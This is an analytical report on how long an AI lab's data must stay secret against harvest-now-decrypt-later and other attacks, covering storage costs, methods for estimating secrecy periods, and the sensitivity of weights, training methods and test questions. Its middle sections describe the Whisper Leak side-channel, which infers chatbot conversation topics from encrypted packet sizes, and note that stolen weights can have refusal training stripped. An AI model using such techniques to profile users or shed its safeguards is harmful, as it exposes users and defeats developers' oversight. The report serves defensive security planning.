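Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, examined whether a collector could afford to keep recorded traffic until a quantum computer can decrypt it. They first checked that a recording contains enough information to be decrypted. No suitable quantum computer exists, so they did not test the quantum step itself and instead gave a program the recorded traffic and the secret keys that such a machine would calculate. The program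 reconstructed the session keys and decrypted the contents for two versions of TLS, for QUIC, a newer protocol that carries the TLS 1.3 handshake, and for SSH, which engineers use to log in to remote servers. The experiment also confirmed that breaking one TLS 1.3 session can open others, because when the two machines later resume with only a pre-shared key, that key comes from the first session.

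The recording takes up little more space than the data inside it. For a TLS 1.3 connection that carries P bytes, the collector has to store about

2,160 + P + 22n bytes

once he has discarded the network headers. The first term is the handshake, and n is the number of encrypted records, each of which can hold 16,384 bytes of data and adds 22 bytes of its own. A 100-megabyte file of evaluation transcripts fills 6,104 records, so its recording is only 0.14% larger than the file. The collector cannot save space by compressing ciphertext, because it looks random. He also has to keep the handshake exactly as it was, since the session keys depend on it.

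Blanco-Romero and colleagues priced storage at $12.16 per terabyte per year, a commercial cloud rate. The last three rows below give their results for global internet traffic of 8,800 exabytes a year (an exabyte is a million terabytes). The first two rows are invented examples on the scale of a single lab, calculated at the same price.

| What the collector keeps | Volume | Storage cost per year (US dollars) |
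|---|---|---|
| One model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 24 |
| A year of traffic from a lab that sends 1,000 terabytes a day | 365,000 terabytes | 4.4 million |
| 1% of a year's global traffic | 88 exabytes | 1.1 billion |
| 10% of a year's global traffic | 880 exabytes | 11 billion |
| All of a year's global traffic | 8,800 exabytes | 107 billion |

The storage bill grows each year as new recordings add to the old ones. Keeping 1% of global traffic for ten years would cost tens of billions of dollars, or perhaps a hundred billion. Magnetic tape is much cheaper, at a one-time cost of $5.25 per terabyte, and can last more than 50 years. Tape to store a year of traffic from the hypothetical lab would cost about $1.9 million.

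These figures leave out the cost of getting access to the traffic, which Blanco-Romero and colleagues excluded because it varies so much. An agency may have to tap undersea cables, or the law may require local internet providers to store the traffic at their own expense, as it does in Russia. So their paper shows that the cost of storage would not stop a state from recording an AI lab's traffic, but the whole operation could still be expensive.

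### Does anyone keep such recordings?

There is good public evidence that states intercept traffic in bulk, and some evidence that they may keep ciphertext. Internal NSA rules from 2009, which the Guardian published in June 2013, allowed the agency to keep encrypted communications for as long as they were of use in codebreaking, but we can't tell from the rules how many it kept. The Guardian also reported that GCHQ kept the contents of tapped cables for only three days, and records of who had communicated with whom for 30. That looks more like a temporary store from which analysts picked what they wanted than a permanent archive, although storage has become much cheaper since then. Blanco-Romero and colleagues also cite the American Section 215 programme as a precedent for bulk collection, but it gathered records of telephone calls, so it is weak evidence about encrypted internet traffic.

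The NSA was much more direct on 2 December 2026, saying that "adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available," as quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The statement accompanied an advisory for the owners, operators and vendors of systems that handle sensitive military and intelligence work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The quoted sentence does not name a country or an intercepted network, and neither report gives a supporting example.

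The NSA may well know of such cases from its own spying and would have reason to keep them secret, so its claim deserves more weight than a vendor's warning. But outsiders cannot check the claim, and the agency had a reason to stress the danger because it wanted its audience to replace expensive equipment quickly. On the same day, the agency and two other government bodies played down a related danger, saying that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Blanco-Romero and colleagues write that harvest now, decrypt later is "not a speculative risk", but they support this by citing agencies' warnings that adversaries "may already be" stockpiling ciphertext, which adds no new evidence.

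Nobody has publicly confirmed that anyone collected ciphertext because they expected to read it with a quantum computer. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence against collection, since a passive tap leaves no trace and the United States kept its Venona codebreaking project from the public for decades. Ciphertext collected for other reasons could also be decrypted later. Investigators recorded Sky ECC traffic for months before they could read most of it, and an agency could keep a similar recording until a quantum computer was ready. Some agencies probably keep some ciphertext, but how much they keep, and whose, is unknown.

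### Why an AI lab is easy to pick out

Sceptics point out that nobody can store all the world's traffic. Outsiders estimate that the NSA's large data centre in Utah can hold exabytes, which is less than a year of global traffic. Decrypting the recordings would be harder still. If a quantum computer needed one hour to break each key exchange, which Blanco-Romero and colleagues consider an aggressive assumption, it could open 8,760 sessions a year. They estimate that the world produces around ten trillion sessions a day. A collector would have to choose what to store and then what to decrypt, so most people's traffic, if it is recorded at all, will probably never be read.

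This argument is much less reassuring for a leading AI developer, because there are only a few of them and they are easy to find. Each connection shows its destination address, and in TLS 1.3 the laptop normally also sends the server's name unencrypted. A collector could use the name to tell an internal code store from a public website. The Encrypted Client Hello extension hides the name, but it helps little if the lab's server has an address that nobody else uses. Storing all of the invented lab's sessions would cost a few million dollars a year, so a state would hardly need to choose among them.

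The two machines also reveal which key exchange they are using. A collector who is waiting for a quantum computer can therefore discard sessions that use a post-quantum method and keep only those that use an older one. As more of the internet switches to post-quantum methods, the collector has fewer sessions to keep. Blanco-Romero and colleagues report that just over half of human traffic on the network of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, had post-quantum protection in late 2025. By December 2026 the share was 73%, according to Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*, which left 27% exposed. These percentages describe people using services behind Cloudflare, so they may not apply to a lab's private links or its contractors' file transfers.

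The collector would still need access to the right cable. Because quantum computing time would be limited, he would also have to guess which of the lab's sessions were worth decrypting, though the traffic itself can help him do this.

### What encrypted traffic reveals without decryption

An eavesdropper can see whom a lab communicates with, when, and roughly how much data it sends, all without breaking the encryption. A burst of large transfers to an evaluator might suggest that a new model is nearly ready. Chatbot traffic can reveal more, because most chatbots stream their answers in small pieces as the model produces them. Each piece contains one or more tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the eavesdropper can see its size and timing.

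In *Whisper Leak*, the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this pattern gives away the topic of a conversation. They used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and put each version to 28 commercial models 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then recorded the encrypted answers and trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and timing alone. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training to test the classifiers on wordings they had not seen.

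The classifiers' scores combine precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier catches. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Conversations with Google's and Amazon's models were harder to classify, with scores between 71% and 84%. Google's models sent many tokens at a time, which hides the size of each token.

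A real eavesdropper would face far more irrelevant traffic. McDonald and Bar Or projected that if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic, an attacker could catch 5% to 20% of those conversations without any false alarms for 17 of the models. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's summary for a general audience, calls this a practical threat but acknowledges that the precision figures are projections.

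The projection is less certain than the main result because the researchers had too few background questions to measure such a rare error. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on all 11,716 of them, its true false alarm rate could be as high as one in 3,900, at the 95% confidence level. That would mean two or three false alarms among 10,000 background conversations. An attacker who detected 20% of the target conversations could then face about 13 false alarms for every correct one. This is a pessimistic estimate for the attacker, and more training data or longer conversations could improve the results.

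McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds random text of varying length to each piece of the answer. In a test on one model hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft says the attack is no longer a practical risk on its service, but 92.9% is still far better than guessing. Sending five tokens at a time and adding fake packets each weakened the attack but did not fully stop it, and the fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

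Anyone who stored chatbot traffic before these fixes took effect still has the original sizes and can keep trying better classifiers on them. They may also learn more than the topic. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Weiss and colleagues, who used token lengths to reconstruct plausible versions of the answers. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a different study that exploited a common method of speeding up models to identify, with over 75% accuracy, which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Random guessing would have been right 2% of the time.

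The most obvious concern for an AI lab is that when an evaluator sends an unreleased model hundreds of similar questions about, say, biological weapons, an eavesdropper might recognise the subject and mark those sessions for later decryption. This would be harder for the eavesdropper than it was for the researchers, who could question the models freely to train their classifiers, because he cannot question an unreleased model.

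### Stealing data that is already readable

An attacker who wants a lab's secrets this year has little reason to wait for a quantum computer. By breaking into a computer at either end of a connection, he can read the data before encryption or after decryption. Blanco-Romero and colleagues accept that such a break-in bypasses their model. The criminals and police forces in the historical cases mostly tried to obtain keys, and there is some evidence that people who target AI companies also prefer the easier methods.

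A rival can train a cheaper model on the answers a lab's model gives, a method known as distillation, without stealing weights or breaking encryption. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities*. Distillation does not give the rival the lab's incident records or internal messages.

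TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone said it had learned from security officials and data-centre operators of one attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the intruders stole intellectual property. The account is second-hand and does not name the company. In October 2026 the NSA joined a warning that hackers linked to the Chinese government were stealing sensitive data with a mixture of automated and manual tools, but the announcement did not mention AI labs.

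On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were poorly protected against state espionage. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below the third of five security levels devised by the American research organisation RAND. Gupta explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that companies at this level can deter criminals but may not be able to stop a sophisticated operation by a state such as China. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the newspaper that they had not fully reached the third level.

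Reuters said it could not verify the report, in an account carried by Daily Sabah. OpenAI told the newspaper that it has several layers of protection and treats model security as a priority, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. The best support for the report comes from Anthropic, which had little to gain from admitting a weakness. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. This assessment concerns how well the companies could resist an attack, and newmoney's *Financial Times* points out that it does not establish that anyone has stolen a model. The RAND levels apply to model weights, so they do not show how well a lab protects its transcripts or messages.

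A state that can break into a lab would probably prefer that to recording the lab's ciphertext, but it can do both. An intruder risks detection and can take only what is on the machines while he has access, but a recording may preserve a transcript that the lab deleted years before the break-in. An intruder may also find old keys that open recordings made without forward secrecy, or steal encrypted backups without finding their keys. The inventory should therefore mark which recordings and backups a single stolen key would open.

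## Methods for estimating how long data must stay secret

The inventory of exposure shows what outsiders may have copied, but not how long each record has to stay secret. The owner can estimate that period in four main ways: by looking it up in a schedule, asking when disclosure would stop hurting anyone, modeling how fast the information loses its value, or sorting records by their type and by who holds them.

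### Fixed schedules

A schedule lists how long each kind of record must stay secret. The owner identifies the kind of record, adds the listed period to the date of creation and checks for exceptions. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set such a schedule for American national security secrets, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) still described it as the governing rule in December 2025.

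An official who classifies a document must choose a date or event for its declassification, based on how long the information will be sensitive. If he cannot settle on a date within 10 years, he marks the document for declassification after 10 years, or after up to 25 if it is sensitive enough. Records of permanent historical value normally lose their classification automatically at the end of the 25th year. Agency heads can exempt nine kinds of information, such as war plans still in force, which moves the limit to 50 years. The identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for 75 years, and anything longer needs the approval of an interagency panel. A document from March 2010 might lose its classification in March 2020, or at the end of 2035, 2060 or 2085.

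The order does not explain why the limits are 10, 25, 50 and 75 years, but it is clearer about which information needs longer protection. The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* says that releasing the names of sources or the designs of weapons may still threaten national security after 25 years. A 75-year limit makes sense for a source, because someone recruited at 25 would be 100 by then, but this is a guess at the reasoning.

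The 25-year limit is also a compromise. The order is partly meant to let Americans know what their government has done, so it accepts some risk in return for openness. A company worried about stolen ciphertext gets no such benefit from accepting that risk. The government has also struggled to keep to its own schedule. David reports in *Can We Finally See Those Records?* that President Clinton ordered mass declassification in 1995, but later orders postponed the deadlines and added exemptions, and relatively few high-level records came out.

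Restricted Data, a legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them, has no release date. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it stays secret until the Department of Energy decides publishing it would not create an undue risk. A bomb design that worked in 1945 would still work today, so its age alone does not make it safe to publish.

The US government keeps each person's census answers confidential for 72 years, a period the Census Bureau and the National Archives agreed on in 1952. The two letters that made the agreement, in the National Archives' *1952 Exchange of Correspondence*, give no reason for the number, and in 1973 the head of the Archives told Congress that his staff had found no explanation in the files. Many people believe that 72 years was once the average lifespan, but this doesn't explain the choice. According to Michigan Public's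 *The U.S. census's 72-year confidentiality rule has a strange history* (2022), life expectancy was 68 in 1952 and almost 73 in 1978, when Congress wrote the period into law.

The 72-year rule probably began as an accident of timing. In 1942 the Census Bureau handed over its records up to 1870, the latest of which were then 72 years old, and an acting head of the Archives testified in 1975 that this had set the precedent. The U.S. Census Bureau's *The 1950 Census Records Release* presents 72 years as a balance between openness and confidentiality, but this looks like a later justification. In 1972, according to the National Archives' *Census Records* (2022), the Bureau argued that its promise of confidentiality required it to keep the records closed forever. A baby counted in 1950 was about 72 when the Archives opened that census in 2022, so the rule does not protect everyone for life. Anyone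 using a number from a schedule should therefore first check how it was chosen.

### The harm test

Separately from the number, the 1952 letters required the Archives to make sure that nobody used the information "to the detriment of any of the persons whose records are involved". Obama's order also has a harm test. An official may classify information only if he can identify or describe the damage that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause, and must declassify it once it no longer meets that test.

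To estimate how long a record must stay secret, its owner first writes down who could be hurt and which readers could hurt them. The owner then asks whether anyone would still be hurt if the record became readable one year after its creation, two years after, and so on. The secrecy period ends in the first year when the answer is no.

Suppose an informant aged 40 tells the police that a gang will move a shipment of weapons in three weeks. After a year, the shipment will have arrived, but the gang could still kill the informant. After 20 years, he would be 60, and some gang members may be out of prison. After 40 years, the risk would be much smaller, though he and they could still be alive. After 60 years, he would be 100, and hardly anyone involved would still be alive. The police might therefore keep their report secret for 60 years. If they remove his name and everything else in the report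 that could identify him, the rest needs protection only until the shipment has arrived and any trials are over. Obama's order likewise requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified, and it allows classification to end after a specified event instead of on a date.

The test can give too early a year if a harm goes away and then comes back. An old diagnosis may do no damage to a woman who has retired, but it could hurt her if she later runs for office, or her grandchildren if the disease is hereditary. Before accepting the year, the owner should ask what could plausibly make the record harmful again.

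The estimate also depends on how much doubt the owner will tolerate. Almost any record could conceivably hurt someone in a hundred years, so if every conceivable harm counted, the secrecy period would never end. Under the order, officials consider only harm they could reasonably expect, and they must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. A company should instead choose the longer period when in doubt, because it cannot re-encrypt a stolen copy if its estimate proves too short, whereas officials can still release a document they have kept secret too long. A company may also want to prevent embarrassment or limit competition, neither of which is enough on its own to justify classification under the order.

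### A decay formula

Some information loses value gradually, so there is no obvious year in which the harm stops. A manufacturer's confidential price list is worth a lot to a rival this month, less next year and almost nothing in ten years. If its value halves at regular intervals, its value after t years is

V(t) = V₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where V₀ is the value at the start and h is the half-life, the time in which the value halves. The owner chooses a threshold, which is the largest loss it is willing to accept. The value falls to the threshold after

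secrecy period = h × log₂(V₀ / threshold)

The logarithm is the number of halvings needed. Suppose the price list is initially worth $640,000 to the rival, its value halves every six months, and the manufacturer can tolerate a loss of $10,000. The ratio of the two amounts is 64, or six halvings, so the list must stay secret for three years.

The table gives the secrecy period in years for other half-lives and ratios.

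| Half-life | Ratio of 16 | Ratio of 64 | Ratio of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 year | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 years | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The half-life affects the secrecy period far more than the starting value does. If the manufacturer had undervalued its list by a factor of 16, the correct period would be five years instead of three. If it had underestimated the half-life by a factor of four, the correct period would be twelve years. Debating whether a secret is worth one million dollars or two is therefore of little use until someone has estimated its half-life.

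Old records are the best guide to how quickly information loses value. If an 18-month-old price list is worth an eighth of what it was worth when new, its value has halved three times, so the half-life is six months. But if it is really worth a quarter, the half-life is nine months, and undervaluing that one document by a factor of two has made the estimated secrecy period three years instead of four and a half.

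The formula also describes radioactive decay, where physics explains the regular halving, but many secrets don't lose value this regularly. A cryptocurrency wallet's secret phrase loses all its value at once when the owner moves the money. A bomb design may become more dangerous as more groups acquire the skill to build it, and a student's diary may be worth nothing until its author becomes prime minister. Such records have no half-life to estimate, so the owner has to go back to the harm test.

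Mixed documents are harder to spot, because they can look as if they fit the formula. Suppose that $620,000 of the price list's value comes from prices that lose half their value every six months, and the other $20,000 from a note about a manufacturing technique that does not age. After a year the document is worth $175,000. A manager who fitted the formula to the fall from $640,000 to $175,000 would expect the value to reach $10,000 after about 3.2 years, but it will never drop below $20,000 while the technique stays valuable.

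### Sorting by data type and holder

A large organisation cannot run the harm test on every file. *The PQC Migration Handbook*, published by the Dutch intelligence service AIVD, the mathematics institute CWI and the research organisation TNO (second edition, 2024), offers a coarser method that starts with who holds the data. An organisation should move to post-quantum cryptography urgently if it holds personal or organisationally sensitive data that other parties would still find interesting in 20 years or more. Hospitals, insurers and governments qualify because of the personal data they hold, the military because of its secrets, and some companies because their sensitive technology interests foreign states. Sports clubs and web shops usually do not qualify, even though they hold names and addresses. The handbook excludes universities as holders of personal data but includes them as holders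 of sensitive knowledge.

Suppliers inherit their customers' categories. In one of the handbook's examples, a recruitment agency that supplies a bank and a hospital has to treat itself as holding both kinds of sensitive data. This is sensible because a thief who wants the hospital's data can look for it at the agency.

The organisation then lists its types of data, with their location, value and classification, and gives each system an impact score. For confidential data, the score is 3, the highest, if an outsider could get hold of the data and it must stay secret for at least ten years. The score is 2 if an outsider could get it but it must stay secret for less than ten years, and 1 if no outsider could realistically get it.

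The ten-year threshold is based on forecasts about quantum computers, not on how long hospital files or trade secrets stay sensitive. Experts cited in the handbook saw a realistic threat in 10 to 20 years. The threshold should change if the forecasts do, so the handbook advises organisations to repeat the assessment periodically.

American guidance uses a calendar date instead. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, told civilian agencies to prioritize several kinds of system, including any with "data expected to remain mission-sensitive in 2030", but excluded national security systems. A record made in 2026 that must stay secret for five years would put its system on the American priority list but get only the middle score in the Dutch scheme.

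Sorting data this way is quick and lets different departments reach consistent answers, but it does not give a number of years. A contract that must stay secret for 12 years and a genome that must stay secret for 80 get the same Dutch score. Mosca's inequality, a rule the handbook later introduces for deciding when to start migrating, requires a number of years, which the owner has to get some other way. Lists of long-lived data help only a little. Bouke (2026), in *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*, writes that diplomatic, health, genomic, identity and financial records need decades of secrecy. That is plausible, but he does not measure it, and "decades" could mean 20 years or 90.

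### Secrets that leak by another route

All four methods assume that encryption is what keeps the information secret. In *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, Swire (2015) argued that secrets that would once have lasted 25 or 50 years now tend to leak much sooner. By "half-life" he means the time until a secret comes out, not the h in the decay formula. If he is right, encrypting a record for 30 years may seem pointless when an insider will probably reveal its contents in five.

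He gives three reasons in Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, a preview of the paper. First, the internet lets leakers publish files without persuading a newspaper to print them, and cheap computing helps outsiders work out what an agency is doing. Second, agencies depend on contractors and technical staff who may feel little loyalty to them. While he served on a panel reviewing American surveillance, nobody he met in the intelligence community called Edward Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader at a Silicon Valley company estimated that more than 90% of its employees would. Third, intelligence agencies increasingly break into ordinary phones and computers, where their targets can detect them, instead of listening from a distance. RAND's *Defining a New Paradigm for Government Secrecy* (2015) adds that in the typewriter era officials could count the copies of their most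 sensitive documents and lock them in safes.

His main example is the theft of personnel records on 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, revealed in 2015. This and his other examples show that large leaks happen, but he does not measure how many secrets of a given age are still intact, and a list of leaks has the same bias as a list of broken codes.

Even so, a rough calculation shows how Swire's argument would apply to an owner. Suppose that half of all secrets of some kind come out by other routes every five years. After 20 years only about 6% would still be secret, and only those would benefit from encryption that still held. If half came out every 25 years, 57% would still be secret after 20, and long-lasting encryption would be worth much more. An owner who expects early leaks should spend more on limiting who can read a record and on keeping fewer copies. The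 owner should also apply Swire's "front-page test" by asking, before a secret project begins, how people would react if they read about it in a newspaper.

Leaks do not shorten the time that data must stay secret. The informant is in danger for as long as the gang could find him, however likely a police officer is to talk. Under Obama's order, too, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify the information. A leak also rarely reveals everything. A newspaper may learn that a project exists while its technical details stay secret for decades, whereas somebody who decrypts an archive gets the full original documents. Leaks also reach only some people, and the Soviet Union learned of the Venona codebreaking decades before the American public did.

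His argument is also about intelligence operations, which attract journalists, whistleblowers and foreign spies. It applies less well to a patient's file, which few people have seen and nobody has a public-spirited reason to leak. Encryption may be the only thing that keeps a thief from reading such records throughout the secrecy period.

### Common mistakes

Owners often use the legal retention period as the secrecy period because the law already sets it. But a retention rule sets how long the owner must keep a record, while the secrecy period depends on how long its disclosure could hurt someone. A hospital may be allowed to destroy a file after ten years, but the patient could live for another fifty. Obama's order also ties secrecy to retention for records without permanent historical value. If they are classified for more than 25 years, they stay classified until the date the agency is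 due to destroy them. This works for the government's own copies, since nothing is left to release after they are destroyed, but not for stolen copies, which a thief will not delete on schedule.

Another mistake is to average over a mixed archive. Suppose 990 files need one year of secrecy and 10 need fifty. The average is about a year and a half, but encryption chosen to last that long would not protect the ten most sensitive files for long enough. Officials who write a new document from several classified sources must give it the longest classification period that applies to any of them. Applying the same rule to an archive is safe, but it can be expensive to protect every file for fifty years because a few need it. It is often cheaper to store those few separately under their own keys. The order similarly calls for putting a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum.

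Judging each record on its own is an easy mistake to miss. A duty roster, a car-park log and a catering order may each be harmless, but together they could show which night a police team prepared for a raid and who was on it. Obama's order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that none of them reveals alone. Intelligence agencies have long combined information in this way, as the FBI did when it identified agents from the Venona cables. Swire points out that amateurs can now do it too. Hobby astronomers, for example, have pooled their observations to track spy satellites.

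An owner should therefore repeat the harm test for the archive as a whole, assuming the reader has every file in it and everything already public. The archive may need to stay secret longer than any single file in it. That period may also grow after the theft, because the thief can combine the archive with data that other people publish or lose years later.

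## How long different kinds of AI development data stay sensitive

The harm test gives an AI lab very different results for different kinds of data. A test question may be useless within two years, while a conversation in which a user described her illness could harm her for the rest of her life.

AI is progressing so fast that some of what a lab keeps secret today may be obsolete or common knowledge in three years, and such data doesn't need encryption that holds for thirty. Researchers have measured how fast models and tests go out of date, and their results support this reasoning for some kinds of data. But hardly any published work covers how long a lab's records stay sensitive, so nearly all the periods below are judgements.

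### Model weights as a commercial secret

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Stolen weights lose much of their commercial value once a developer releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download for free.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models. It compared them using an index that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which put it between the closed models GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from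 November 2025 (153.5).

The method favors open models because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of trials in which the researchers randomly resample the benchmark results. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Even that may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and the leading labs do not always release their best models. Comparisons limited to private tests put the lag at roughly eight to ten months. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which used another index, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older.

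A rival can also train an equally capable model itself, and this gets cheaper every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much cheaper by relating a model's capability C to its training compute F, the number of calculations its developer used to train it:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how strongly capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Three families of Llama models, each with its own fixed training recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on k. Two of the families imply a factor of 4 or 5, the third implies 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

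Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found a factor of 2 to 6 a year. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 for developers catching up to a level someone else has already reached, as a rival deciding whether to steal would be.

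Suppose stealing a model would save a rival $100 million in training compute today, and the owner could tolerate a loss of $1 million. The decay formula then gives these secrecy periods.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Half-life of the saving | Time until the saving is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 6.6 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 2.0 years |
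| 50 times | 2.1 months | 1.2 years |

Cheaper chips would shorten these times. They would be longer for a rival without access to the newest methods, because its costs would fall more slowly. The leading labs also keep moving ahead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so the largest models from two years ago used roughly a twenty-fifth of the training compute of the newest ones.

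A reasonable estimate is that model weights stay commercially sensitive for one to three years. This period would be longer if algorithmic progress slowed or if the developers of the best open-weight models stopped releasing them. It would end immediately if the lab published the weights.

### Why old weights can still do harm

Language models memorise some of their training data. Researchers have prompted older models into repeating names, phone numbers and addresses word for word. If a lab trained a model only on public web pages, a thief could find most of the memorised text elsewhere. But if the lab also used customers' documents or private conversations, the weights could expose private information about people decades after the model stopped being competitive.

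Stolen weights also come without working safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a closed developer can monitor its users, ban some of them and improve its safeguards over time. The developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often undo that training easily. A thief could do the same with a private copy.

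An old model keeps its dangerous abilities, but stealing it does less additional harm once anyone can download a model that does the same things. Open-weight models have been catching up quickly in hacking. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models that were four to seven months older. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

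These lags may get longer. AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Governments or developers might decide that models with certain biological abilities are too dangerous to release. A stolen copy could then remain the only model of its kind without safeguards for years. Two to ten years seems a sensible estimate of how long data on dangerous abilities stays sensitive in general, and the estimate should be longer for abilities that nobody can defend against well.

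A lab can't easily remove memorised passages from a model's weights, so the whole file needs protection for as long as its most sensitive contents do. Before using the shorter commercial period, a lab therefore has to check what the model memorised and what it can do without safeguards.

### Training methods

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million are just a few lines of code, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*. A thief might find such a secret by decrypting a single message, but would need to decrypt terabytes to get a model's weights.

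Most methods probably lose their value about as fast as weights do, since rivals work on the same problems and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. A few may stay valuable much longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined which changes had made language models more efficient. At the amounts of compute in use in 2023, the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer accounted for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Nearly all current language models rely on the Transformer. Most of the remaining gains came from better balancing model size and the amount of data.

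Researchers published both ideas, so we do not know how long rivals would have needed to find them independently. But developers still use the Transformer nine years after its invention, so it would still be a very valuable secret if one lab had kept it and nobody else had thought of it.

A method like this can even become more valuable with age. The Epoch AI essay reports that the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM for the same result in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. A thief would therefore gain more from the method as he bought more computers, which is the opposite of what the decay formula assumes. The experiments were tiny by the standards of a leading lab, so the size of the effect at that scale is uncertain.

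The same essay argues that better data may explain much of the progress usually credited to algorithms. If that is right, a lab's methods for filtering and generating training data deserve as much protection as its code.

One to three years of secrecy seems enough for ordinary methods. Five to ten years is safer for a rare method that rivals have not found, though that is little more than a guess. The lab may not know which kind it has when it encrypts the records, so it should use the longer period for any method that brought an unusually large improvement. The need for secrecy ends early if someone else publishes the idea.

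### Test questions

A held-out evaluation item is spoiled as soon as it is disclosed. If the question and answer reach the web, developers may train on them without noticing, and a model can then answer from memory. Earlier results remain valid, but nobody can fully trust later ones. Such contamination, along with deliberate tuning, may explain why open-weight models do better on public tests than on private ones.

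Even if a test never leaks, it becomes useless once models answer nearly every question correctly, because their scores no longer distinguish them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly this can happen. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% in a run described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, solved 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. LLM Reference, a site that lists Epoch's results, shows a perfect score for GPT-6.1 Sol in a run from 29 September.

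So the test had lasted about 14 months. The scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch corrected the problem set during that time, but this hardly affects the overall result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* likewise observes that most recent benchmarks saturate within one to two years, meaning that the best models approach the maximum score.

FrontierMath's owners also prepared for disclosure by keeping some problems secret. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI had (25%) and 11 of the 20 it did not (55%). Training on the shared solutions should have produced the opposite pattern. The difference is not statistically significant, so it does not rule out a small effect from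 such training, but nobody could have checked for one this way without the 20 secret problems.

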